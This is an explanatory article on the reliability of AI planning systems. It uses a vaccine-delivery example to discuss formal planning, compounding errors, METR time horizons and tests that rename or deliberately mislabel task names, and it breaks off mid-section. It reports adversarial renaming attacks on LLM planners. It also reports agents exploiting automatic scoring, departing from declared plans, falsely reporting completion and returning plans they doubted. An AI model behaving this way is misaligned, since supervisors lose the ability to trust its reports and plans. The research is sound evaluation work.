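# Robustness and truthfulness in AI planning systems

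## What an AI planning system does

An AI planning system takes a starting situation, a set of available actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions meant to reach the goal. Engineers have long used such systems to route deliveries, schedule spacecraft observations and direct robots. Many newer systems use large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text they are given. Much of the appeal of these models is that they can plan from a request in ordinary English, without anyone first writing the task in a formal language, but there is no guarantee that their plans will work.

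Whether people can rely on a system's plans depends partly on its robustness and truthfulness. A system is robust if it keeps performing well when the inputs, the conditions or the amount of search change, including when an opponent chooses the changes. It is truthful if it asserts only what is true, with confidence that fits the evidence. Truthfulness matters because every plan depends on assertions, for example that a road is open or that the previous step worked.

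### The planning task

Suppose a health agency must move 40 boxes of refrigerated vaccine from a depot to three clinics within 48 hours, starting at 8 in the morning. Clinic A needs 20 boxes, clinic B needs 12 and clinic C needs 8. The agency has one cooled truck, which holds 20 boxes. Clinics B and C lie beyond a bridge that closes from 10 at night until 6 in the morning. The agency gets its weather report from the web.

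*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses the standard formal definition of a planning task, which has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function γ, an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states G. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. The transition function gives the state γ(s, a) that results from performing action a in state s. If γ(s, a) is undefined, a is not applicable in s. A plan is a list of actions a₁, …, a_T. It is executable if each action is applicable when its turn comes, so that s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) exists at every step. An executable plan is valid if its last state s_T belongs to G, and a task is solvable if it has at least one valid plan.

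One candidate plan for the vaccine is to load 20 boxes, drive to clinic A, unload them, return to the depot, load the other 20, cross the bridge, and leave 12 boxes at clinic B and 8 at clinic C. If each box is counted separately, the plan has 40 loadings, 40 unloadings and four drives, or 84 actions. If the truck reaches the bridge at 10:30 p.m., the crossing is not applicable and the whole plan is invalid.

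There are too many states to list one by one. Each of the 40 boxes can be in the truck or at any of four places, which gives 5⁴⁰ arrangements, about 9 × 10²⁷, before the truck's limit rules some out. Planning researchers therefore describe tasks in a compact notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which the computer scientist Drew McDermott released in 1998. A PDDL description has two parts, as Fox and Long explain in *PDDL2.1* (2011), which describes the version that added numbers and durations. The "domain" describes the possible kinds of action, and many tasks can share it. The "problem" lists the particular objects, every fact that holds at the start, and the goal.

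Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Take loading. To load a box onto a truck, the box and the truck must be at the same place and the truck must have room for at least one more box. Afterwards the box is in the truck and no longer at that place, and the truck has room for one box fewer. In PDDL:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?b - box ?t - truck ?p - place)
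  :precondition (and (parked ?t ?p)
                     (stored ?b ?p)
                     (>= (room ?t) 1))
  :effect (and (not (stored ?b ?p))
               (in ?b ?t)
               (decrease (room ?t) 1)))
```

Names with question marks are blanks a planner fills with actual objects, so this one entry covers all 40 boxes at every place. Facts not listed in the effect don't change. Leaving numbers aside, the new state is s′ = (s \ Del) ∪ Add, which means the old facts minus those the action deletes, plus those it adds.

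The bridge needs one more device, because it opens and closes whatever the agency does. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011), an overview of a planning competition, describes "timed initial literals", facts that become true or false at times known in advance. With hours counted from 8 in the morning, the bridge's timetable is:

```
(open bridge)
(at 14 (not (open bridge)))
(at 22 (open bridge))
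(at 38 (not (open bridge)))
(at 46 (open bridge))
```

Every crossing then has `(open bridge)` as one of its conditions. The deadline can be expressed in the same way, as a fact that every unloading requires and that becomes false at hour 48. A weather forecast is harder to express because it is text about uncertain events, and a person or program has to decide which facts about the roads to derive from it.

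McDermott's maxim for the planning language PDDL was "physics, not advice", meaning that a description should state how actions change the world and leave the search for a plan to the planner. Such a description is a world model. Fox and Long add that any such model simplifies the world, which limits the guarantees a planner can provide.

### Soundness and completeness

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A classical planner, which is a program that searches through the states of a formal description, can be both sound and complete.

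Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) describe greedy best-first search, a common planning method, in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*. The program keeps a queue of states that it has reached but not yet explored. It takes the state with the lowest remaining cost, according to a rough estimate, and works out the result of every action applicable there. If one of the results satisfies the goal, the program returns the actions that led to it. Otherwise it adds the states it has not met before to the queue and repeats the process.

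The program is sound because it extends a path only with applicable actions and reports success only at a goal. It is complete if the number of states is finite, because it must then either reach a goal or run out of states, and an empty queue proves that no plan exists. The vaccine task has a finite number of states if its description counts time in fixed units, such as quarter-hours up to hour 48. A bad estimate makes the search slower but not incorrect, as long as it never causes the program to discard a state from which the goal is still reachable.

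A complete planner is guaranteed to find a plan, if one exists, only when it has unlimited time and memory. With 10²⁷ arrangements of boxes, a search that treats every box as different could run for longer than the vaccine keeps, and even prize-winning planners leave many competition tasks unsolved within their time and memory limits. Soundness guarantees only that a plan is valid according to the description the planner is given. If the description omits that the truck's cooling unit fails on very hot days, a sound planner can return a valid plan that delivers spoiled vaccine.

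A language model writes a plan the way it writes any other text, one fragment at a time, picking a likely continuation at each point. Nothing in that procedure ensures that the next action is applicable, and it keeps no queue of the possibilities left to try. As a result, planning with a language model does not guarantee that a plan will be valid, or that the model will find one when one exists, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp state in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025).

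The lack of completeness is clearest on impossible tasks. Suppose engineers close the bridge for the whole 48 hours. A complete planner explores everything the truck can still do and reports that no plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave unsolvable tasks to four models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families and told them how to declare a task unsolvable. The models did so correctly in 32 of 360 attempts. They wrongly declared a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts. These are older models without training for long reasoning, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but no amount of training makes a model's answer a proof that no plan exists.

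Engineers can recover the guarantees by putting ordinary software around the model. Chen and colleagues had language models write short programs that choose the next action. If a program picked an inapplicable action, the surrounding code replaced it with a random applicable one. The code returned a plan only on reaching the goal, so every plan it returned was valid. It could also run without ever reaching the goal, so the method is sound but not complete. In a second design, the model's program only estimated how far each state was from the goal, and an exhaustive search found the plan. This design is sound and, for finite tasks, also complete. In both designs the guarantees come from the surrounding code, so they would hold even with a much worse model.

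Language models don't guarantee correct plans, and for some years there were doubts that they could plan at all. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) reported that GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30 percent of problems in Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks. He argued that the models retrieve approximate matches from their training text rather than plan. His group's benchmark, PlanBench, is now close to solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 percent on four of its problem sets without help from planning software. Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier models also rival specialised planners on much harder problems. The more practical question of when anyone can rely on a particular plan remains.

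### Four jobs for a language model

*A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) sorts the uses of language models in search into three roles: a policy, which proposes actions; a transition model, which predicts what an action will lead to; and an evaluator, which scores the candidates. A system that works for people also has to report to those in charge. One model may do all four jobs. In a system that plans routes for an agency, for example, a single wrong belief about a bridge can then affect the route, its score and the report to the agency.

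Most people who ask whether a model can plan are asking whether it can propose actions. The model may propose only the next action or a whole sequence. *A Review of Prominent Paradigms for LLM-Based Agents* (2024) calls it an "actor" in the first case and a "planner" in the second. Bad proposals mostly fail because they include an action whose preconditions are not met. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, between 46 and 64 percent of the complete plans for solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action, depending on the prompting method, and such plans made up 89 percent of the failures. Plans in which every step was possible but the goal was not reached were much rarer. Kambhampati suggests that readers overlook inapplicable actions because models are good at general planning knowledge, such as the advice in a guide to organising a wedding. A plan at that level reads well because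 it leaves out the ways steps can interfere with each other. For example, "Deliver to the clinics in two trips" is good advice, but the agency still needs to know which boxes travel first and when the truck crosses the bridge.

Predicting means working out what the world will look like after an action. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful case. A robot had to carry a box from one table to another and was not allowed to put anything on a surface it had not yet looked at. Looking while holding the box would have tipped out the multimeter inside, so the language model had the robot inspect the destination table before fetching the box. In a longer trial, the same system relied on an old view of the table when setting a box down, but this caused no problem because there was still plenty of space.

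When its predictions are wrong, the system plans for a situation that does not exist. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) measures these errors with a "hallucinated-state rate", the share of predicted facts that disagree with the actual state, and warns that one wrong prediction can mislead later decisions. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of plans is only weakly related to a learned world model's total error, but strongly related to its error on the variables that matter for the decision. A model of the vaccine delivery that was right about the bridge could be wrong about the traffic in every town and do little harm.

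Prediction also seems to involve more than one skill. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed small open models' answers to eight kinds of planning question and found two separate abilities. One is working out whether a single action is possible now and what it would change. The other is working out which situations are reachable at all and which ones every successful plan must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. A model with this profile would correctly work out that loading a box leaves 19 spaces, but could miss that every valid plan brings the truck back to the depot. It is unclear whether frontier models have the same gap, since the largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters.

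An agent can often check the current state of the world instead of predicting it, but the older models seldom did. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let them act step by step and gave them a tool for checking the state, the models used it before only 7.3 percent of their actions.

Scoring decides which candidate plan goes ahead, and it can pass bad plans or reject good ones. Kambhampati reports that models checking their own plans did both, and that performance fell as a result. Adding a second call to the same model as a critic did not help in the step-by-step tests either. Impossible actions ended 66 percent of attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67 percent without it, while the share of attempts that ran out of steps rose from 0.6 percent to 15 percent with the critic. The critic had only the same information as the first call, so it had little basis for a better judgement.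 An evaluator can also measure the wrong quantity accurately. If it counts boxes delivered and ignores their temperature, it will score a fast route in a warm truck too highly. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes an independent program that passes only valid plans, which avoids the model's errors of judgement where a formal description of the task exists.

People act on the system's reports, so a false one can undo good work elsewhere in the system. Lima and colleagues had each robot skill report briefly whether it had succeeded and, if not, why. They warn that without these messages, the model may invent a plausible but false cause for a failure. Their system sometimes explained how to do a task but did not attempt it, so they added a second model to check the log for whether an attempt had been made. When asked to do a somersault, the agricultural robot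 correctly refused, but then offered driving patterns that it could not perform either.

A system can also misreport before it acts, because a plan shown to a supervisor is a statement about what the system will do. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that an agent may depart from the plan it declared, or follow one that suits the task badly. If the agency approves a daytime crossing and the truck sets off for the bridge at nine in the evening, the system is carrying out a plan the agency did not approve. If the system then reports that all 40 boxes have arrived while eight are still in the truck, nobody will send another vehicle for them.

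## Why small errors in a language model can ruin a plan

An error rate that hardly matters in single answers can make a long plan likely to fail. Suppose a language model gets 99.9 percent of steps right when a user words a request one way, and 99 percent when the user words it another way. Someone who asks one question at a time would probably not notice the difference. But if a plan has 100 steps, a single wrong step ruins it, and errors occur independently, the plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time with the first wording and about 37 percent with the second.

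That is the heart of the argument that a planner built on a non-robust model is unreliable. The argument has four premises:

1. A plan succeeds only if many steps hold together.
2. Some errors go unnoticed, or nobody can undo them.
3. The same model often proposes a plan and checks it.
4. People rely on plans that they cannot fully check.

All four are plausible. How unreliable a planner would be under each depends on how errors are distributed across the steps and how many someone catches in time.

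### How errors add up

If each action succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n actions succeed with probability pⁿ. The vaccine delivery takes 84 actions. If each action has a 99 percent chance of success, the delivery succeeds about 43 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per action, it succeeds about 92 percent of the time.

A plan's chance of success depends on whether errors occur independently, as well as on how often they occur. Suppose a model gets 99 percent of steps right on average, in plans of 100 steps. If one plan in every 100 is wrong at every step and the rest have no errors, 99 percent of plans succeed. But none succeed if every plan contains exactly one error. The accuracy per step is the same in both cases, so nobody can work out how reliable a plan is from that figure alone.

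Real planners fall somewhere in between. One wrong belief about the bridge can spoil several steps of the same plan, and when errors cluster like this, pⁿ is too low. An early error can also make later ones more likely, which makes pⁿ too high if p is the accuracy of the first few steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found this second effect. It gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, and tested only whether they could carry out a long series of simple look-ups and additions. Accuracy per step fell as the series went on, partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but training models to reason before answering largely removed it.

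### Catching errors in time

Repairing errors can improve a planner's chance of success as much as making fewer of them. If a planner makes an error in a share e of its steps, and a check catches and repairs a share r of those errors, the remaining error rate is e(1 − r). With one error in 100 steps, repairing nine in ten lowers the rate to one in 1,000, the same reduction as using a model that makes a tenth as many errors. The chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37 percent to about 90 percent. To complete 100 steps 99 percent of the time, the same planner would need to repair about 99 errors in every 100.

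Lima and colleagues built status reports into their robots' skills. These reports catch some errors at once, such as a call with invalid settings or an object out of reach, and the model can then correct the call or try something else. But the robot cannot directly sense whether it is holding an object, and the model gets no warning when its information about the room is out of date.

The harm from an error also depends on when someone notices it. If the depot staff notice that a box is missing from the second load, they lose a minute, but if the driver notices at clinic C just after 10 at night, the truck can't go back over the bridge for another eight hours. And nobody can restore vaccine that has become too warm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adopts a set of reliability measures from Rabanser and colleagues that counts recoverability, meaning whether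 people can detect, stop or reverse a failure, separately from how often failures happen.

The number of steps in a plan is therefore a poor guide to its risk. If the staff catch and fix every mistake in loading and unloading, only the four drives can ruin the delivery. With a 99 percent chance of success on each drive, the delivery's chance of success rises from 43 percent to 96 percent, even though the model is no better.

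The figure of nine errors in ten assumes that the checker doesn't share the planner's mistakes, but it may well share them if one model does both jobs. If half of the errors escape the check for this reason, and it still catches nine in ten of the rest, 100 steps all succeed about 58 percent of the time instead of 90. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that run on the same model. Searching through many candidates makes this worse, because the planner tends to find the ones its evaluator overrates.

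A human supervisor could supply the independent check, but often lacks the information to do so. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, though no single component seems to have failed. A supervisor at the health agency could likewise read all 84 actions and find nothing wrong, yet not know that the bridge changed its hours last week. Looking up every such fact would take much of the time that the planner was supposed to save.

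### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The best-known measurements of how AI agents cope with long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. The horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

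Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

An agent that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks may still be too unreliable for a plan that would take a dispatcher an afternoon. No health agency would accept a planner that fails half the time, so the useful measure is how long a task can be if the agent must succeed nine times in ten, or 99 times in 100.

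In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate how long a task an AI system can complete at different success rates. Suppose the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. If the system completes tasks of length h half the time, then h is its half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). A system with a 27-hour half-life would succeed 90 percent of the time on tasks of about 4 hours, and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes.

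METR's figures suggest that this is too generous. It measured a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A constant risk would imply an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, but the actual figure was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. METR's curve has the form 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the two GPT-5 figures imply a β of about 0.8. The table applies both formulas to a 27-hour horizon.

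| Success rate | Longest task if risk is constant | Longest task on METR's curve, with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |

The last column is only a rough guide, because newer models may have a different slope. METR itself does not publish 99 percent horizons. It says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if a faulty set-up makes one task in 100 impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 99 percent.

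The constant-risk model fails partly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a language model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, an agent that tried each task six times would succeed every time on only one task in 64. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found another departure from constant risk. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

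If a health agency makes similar deliveries every week, its planner may almost never fail at them, and a few dozen trial runs would show this. But if the planner always fails at a task, trying again won't help. Long tasks look less predictable. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours each. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, reliably solved four of them and solved another ten only some of the time.

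The horizons are also uncertain. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January version of the task collection, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than 8 hours had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the November result anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

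### Will better models solve the problem?

There is a strong case that anyone whose plans stay the same length could wait for agents to become reliable enough. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50 percent horizon, because the 50 and 80 percent trends are very similar. If so, and if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then in about 22 months agents would complete 27-hour tasks 99 percent of the time under the constant-risk model. With GPT-5's slope, it would take about 29 months.

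But people tend to give better models longer tasks. If users keep lengthening tasks until the model succeeds only half the time, they will see it fail half the time however much it improves. A better model solves the problem for the vaccine delivery, but the problem returns when the agency asks it to plan a year's deliveries to the whole country.

METR's tasks also differ greatly from ordinary work. METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can score, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in OpenAI's own research, its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks to do with running trained models. METR found a success rate close to that 46 percent on 27-hour tasks, which are about ten times as long.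 Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80 percent success and found that extrapolations based on METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The size of that gap is disputable, because some tasks inside a company may be impossible for anyone, and the extrapolations rest on a general index of model ability, not direct tests.

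Models also fell short in other tests of real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Many plans depend on this kind of judgement, such as deciding whether a forecast is bad enough to delay a truck.

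So better models weaken the argument, and it may no longer hold for short plans with clear goals. There is much less reason to expect it to fail soon for long plans in messy conditions.

### Are human planners any better?

People also forget boxes and misread timetables. Even METR's skilled testers often failed, and on some tasks none succeeded. METR bases its human times only on successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts too would raise the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because the tasks would look harder.

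*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a fairer comparison based on the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. On this measure, models would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027, though the estimate is very uncertain.

A planner doesn't have to be perfect to be better than the alternative. If a tired dispatcher gets one delivery in ten wrong, a model that gets one in twenty wrong is an improvement. But METR's testers are the wrong people to compare the model with, because they come to each task with little background, much like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who has run the same route for years knows that the bridge sometimes closes early.

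People's errors are also more varied than a model's. Suppose 100 health agencies each employ a dispatcher who has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. Usually one delivery fails or none does, and a neighbouring agency can lend a truck. If all 100 agencies instead use the same model, and it has a 1 percent chance of misreading that day's weather report, nothing goes wrong on most days, but about once in 100 days every delivery fails. The average number of failures is the same, but when every delivery fails on the same day, no agency has a truck to lend.

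### Is it enough to check the outcome?

A language model's errors need not ruin a plan if a dependable test catches them before anyone uses the result. For example, when a program can check a mathematical proof line by line, it doesn't matter how many wrong turns the model took on the way. With such a test, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts can be very useful, because the test rejects the other nine. This is the best reply to the argument from compounding errors, and it explains why AI has advanced so fast in mathematics and coding.

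Automatic scoring works only as well as the test it uses. Before METR publishes a time horizon, its staff look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring method without doing the task, and correct those scores by hand. METR also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

Pan and colleagues point out that an agent can reach a correct answer through unsafe actions. If the truck crosses the bridge a minute before it closes and gets everything there on time, the result looks perfect, and the agency will probably use the same plan again. Pan and colleagues also argue that an agent behaves reliably when it hands a task it cannot complete to a person. Checking only outcomes would count that as a failure and favour a planner that took the risk.

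The more basic difficulty is that people learn the outcome of many plans too late to correct them. The agency finds out whether the vaccine stayed cold only after it has used up both the vaccine and the 48 hours.

### Which plans are at risk

The argument is weakest for plans that people can try out quickly and safely, such as a draft timetable or a change to a test copy of some software. These plans can fail 63 times in 100 and still be useful, even if nobody checks the individual steps, as long as someone can recognise a success at the end.

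Plans are riskier when people can undo them only for a limited time. An agent that orders the wrong syringes has done little harm if someone notices within the return period. If no one is supervising the agent, that period may end before anyone notices, making the mistake permanent.

The argument that small errors can ruin a plan holds for irreversible steps unless a supervisor has information that the planner lacked. A dispatcher who phones the bridge operator before the truck leaves has such information, but one who just reads and approves the planner's own summary does not, and adds little protection. Without a supervisor, the argument applies in full, and a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours is the wrong measure. The 99 percent horizon, which is probably a matter of minutes, is closer to what matters.

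The decision to let such a plan go ahead should depend on how severe its failures could be, as well as on its success rate. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and note that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. If one planner makes one delivery in 100 an hour late and another spoils one truckload in 100, they have the same success rate, but only the first is fit to send out a truck unsupervised.

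## Robustness to how the task is described

A planner is robust to how a task is described if its plans stay valid when the same task is described differently. Most tasks have many valid plans, so a tester can't just reword the task and check that the plan stays the same, as they could with a question that has one right answer. For example, a planner may send a truck to clinic A first under one wording and last under another, and both plans can be valid.

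### When two descriptions give the same task

Suppose a function f matches the states and actions in one description one-to-one with those in another. The descriptions give the same task if f matches the initial states with each other, matches goal states with goal states, and preserves the results of actions: γ′(f(s), f(a)) = f(γ(s, a)), with each side defined only when the other is. Then a plan a₁, …, a_T is valid under the first description exactly when f(a₁), …, f(a_T) is valid under the second, because each step leads to the matching state.

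A planner is robust to a change in how tasks are described if, on each task, it is equally likely to return a valid plan under the old and new descriptions. To check a plan made from the new description, a tester translates it back into the original terms and sees whether it works there. A planner that always fails is also robust by this definition, so robustness is of little use without a good success rate.

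Here are three changes that leave the vaccine delivery the same:

- The agency renames the depot, the clinics and the bridge K1 to K5. A plan that says "drive to K2" translates back to "drive to clinic A".
- A dispatcher replaces "deliver 20 boxes to A, 12 to B and 8 to C within 48 hours" with "A needs 20 boxes, B a dozen and C eight, all by 8 in the morning the day after tomorrow".
- Someone adds a paragraph about who built the bridge and when the council last painted it.

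A planner that ignored the goal would pass all three tests, so a tester should also make a change that should alter the plan, such as swapping the quantities for clinics B and C. *MetaAct* (2026) reports a test of this kind on small programs that block some of an agent's actions. Four kinds of harmless rewriting, including paraphrases and an added irrelevant clause, changed none of the programs' decisions over 715 actions. Changing the goal's meaning led the programs to block 22 more actions.

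The definition is harder to apply when a description leaves something out. Suppose the agency also renames the vaccine "cargo type 3". If the description states that the boxes must stay cold, the new name removes nothing the planner needs. But the PDDL entry for loading a box doesn't mention temperature, so the planner would have to infer from the word "vaccine" that the truck shouldn't stand in the sun with its cooling off. If a planner given only the new name parks the truck in the sun, the fault lies in the description, because the renaming removed information that the planner needed.

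A fair test therefore needs a standard of validity that doesn't change with the wording. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave the models only a prose description and checked whether their plans were valid against a hidden formal description.

### Replacing every name

The most thorough way to change a description without changing the task is to replace every name in it with a random string. A classical planner is unaffected, because it checks only whether names match. Corrêa and colleagues used this change to test how much language models rely on the names' meanings.

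The study used 360 newly created tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, to reduce the risk that the tasks were in the models' training data. The domains include box-pushing puzzles and deliveries by truck, and some Blocks World tasks have hundreds of blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, but could not use tools. A standard validation program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task.

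| Planner | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best classical planner with the original names, and almost as many when random strings replaced them. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks with random strings than with the original names. Both models clearly improved on GPT-4.1, which solved none with random strings, but two leading models can still differ greatly in how much they depend on names.

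With random strings in place of the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 18 fewer tasks across seven domains and four more in the eighth. Its total fell by 14, but the outcome changed on at least 22 tasks. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's success doesn't seem to come from recognising familiar puzzles under their new names. Its reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure and never recognised the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. It also wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of about 65,000 tokens, the fragments in which a model writes text. Part of its robustness therefore comes from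 extra computation, and may shrink if a user limits that computation.

### Names that mislead

In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) tested names chosen to mislead, rather than random strings. They trained a small language model to propose names that made a larger one fail. In one of their tasks, an agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, walk to a locked door and open it. They used a solver to verify each renamed task before giving it to the models.

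DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 83 percent of these unlocking tasks with the original names, 73 percent with random English words and 14 percent with the misleading names. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 93 percent to 16 percent, even though Obadinma and Zhu had trained the attack against a different model. All of the models they tested date from 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that newer models handle meaningless names better, but they are little evidence of how newer models handle names chosen to mislead.

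Feedback improved DeepSeek-R1's performance on the unlocking tasks with misleading names. The model solved 53 percent of them when it acted one step at a time and saw the result of each action.

The largest fall was in LLMFP, a framework in which the model turns the task into a formal problem and writes code to solve it. With DeepSeek-R1, its success on the unlocking task fell from 98 percent to 3 percent. Names affect how the model writes the solver's input, even though they don't affect the solver itself. But the 3 percent result is weak evidence against solvers, because Obadinma and Zhu had no suitable solver for this task and gave the framework only a program for testing plans. In Blocks World, where that limitation did not apply, success fell from 72 percent to 30 percent, and random words alone lowered it to 36 percent.

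In an easier task, where the agent only has to walk up to an object, Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to replace the misleading names with sensible ones. It recovered most of the meanings, including those of names that had made it fail. Obadinma and Zhu suggest that models struggle to interpret names and plan at the same time. When the names made the model fail, its reasoning contained about 4 signs of self-correction on average, such as "wait" or "however", compared with 34 when they didn't.

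In one Blocks World attempt, DeepSeek-R1 noted that its first action might not be applicable but still returned the plan, with an explanation of why each step would work. For the health agency, this would be worse than no plan, because a dispatcher without a plan knows to make one by hand. It is therefore useful to count refusals separately from invalid plans, as *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) does in its tests with scrambled names.

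### Would anyone use such names?

One objection is that nobody describes a real delivery in random strings, let alone in names designed to confuse the planner. If people always use sensible names, a planner that relies on them is using the information it has, as a human dispatcher would.

The objection is right about the 14 percent, which comes from a deliberate search for bad names and so doesn't predict how often a planner will fail in ordinary use. The 73 percent with random words is a better guide to what happens when names are merely odd. But in Blocks World, even random words cut the success rate of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 93 percent to 21 percent.

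But arbitrary names are common in software. Obadinma and Zhu cite automatically generated identifiers in office workflows, unfamiliar functions in a company's code, and categories a robot has learned for itself. A health agency's database may well list its clinics as LOC-0047 and LOC-0048. Names can also be misleading by accident. If clinic B moves into the old depot and staff still call the building "the depot", a planner that relies on the name may send the truck to the wrong place to load.

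Obadinma and Zhu also mention attackers, who could rename the tools or places in a planner's files without changing how anything works. This seems less worrying, because an attacker with that much access could often instead insert instructions for the planner to follow.

The best argument for renaming tests is that they can expose a difference between planners that ordinary tests miss. Two planners may score equally on familiar descriptions even though one keeps track of the state and the other relies on which words usually go together. Only the first will still work when the words change. Renaming is therefore a good way to find out how a planner works, but an agency with sensible names should care more about what happens when its staff phrase a request differently.

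### Ordinary paraphrases

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing an airline booking. They ran each task five times with its original wording and had a language model write five paraphrases in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations.

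Their measure of outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs on task t that succeed. Their measure of prompt robustness is

R = min(accuracy with paraphrases / accuracy with original wording, 1).

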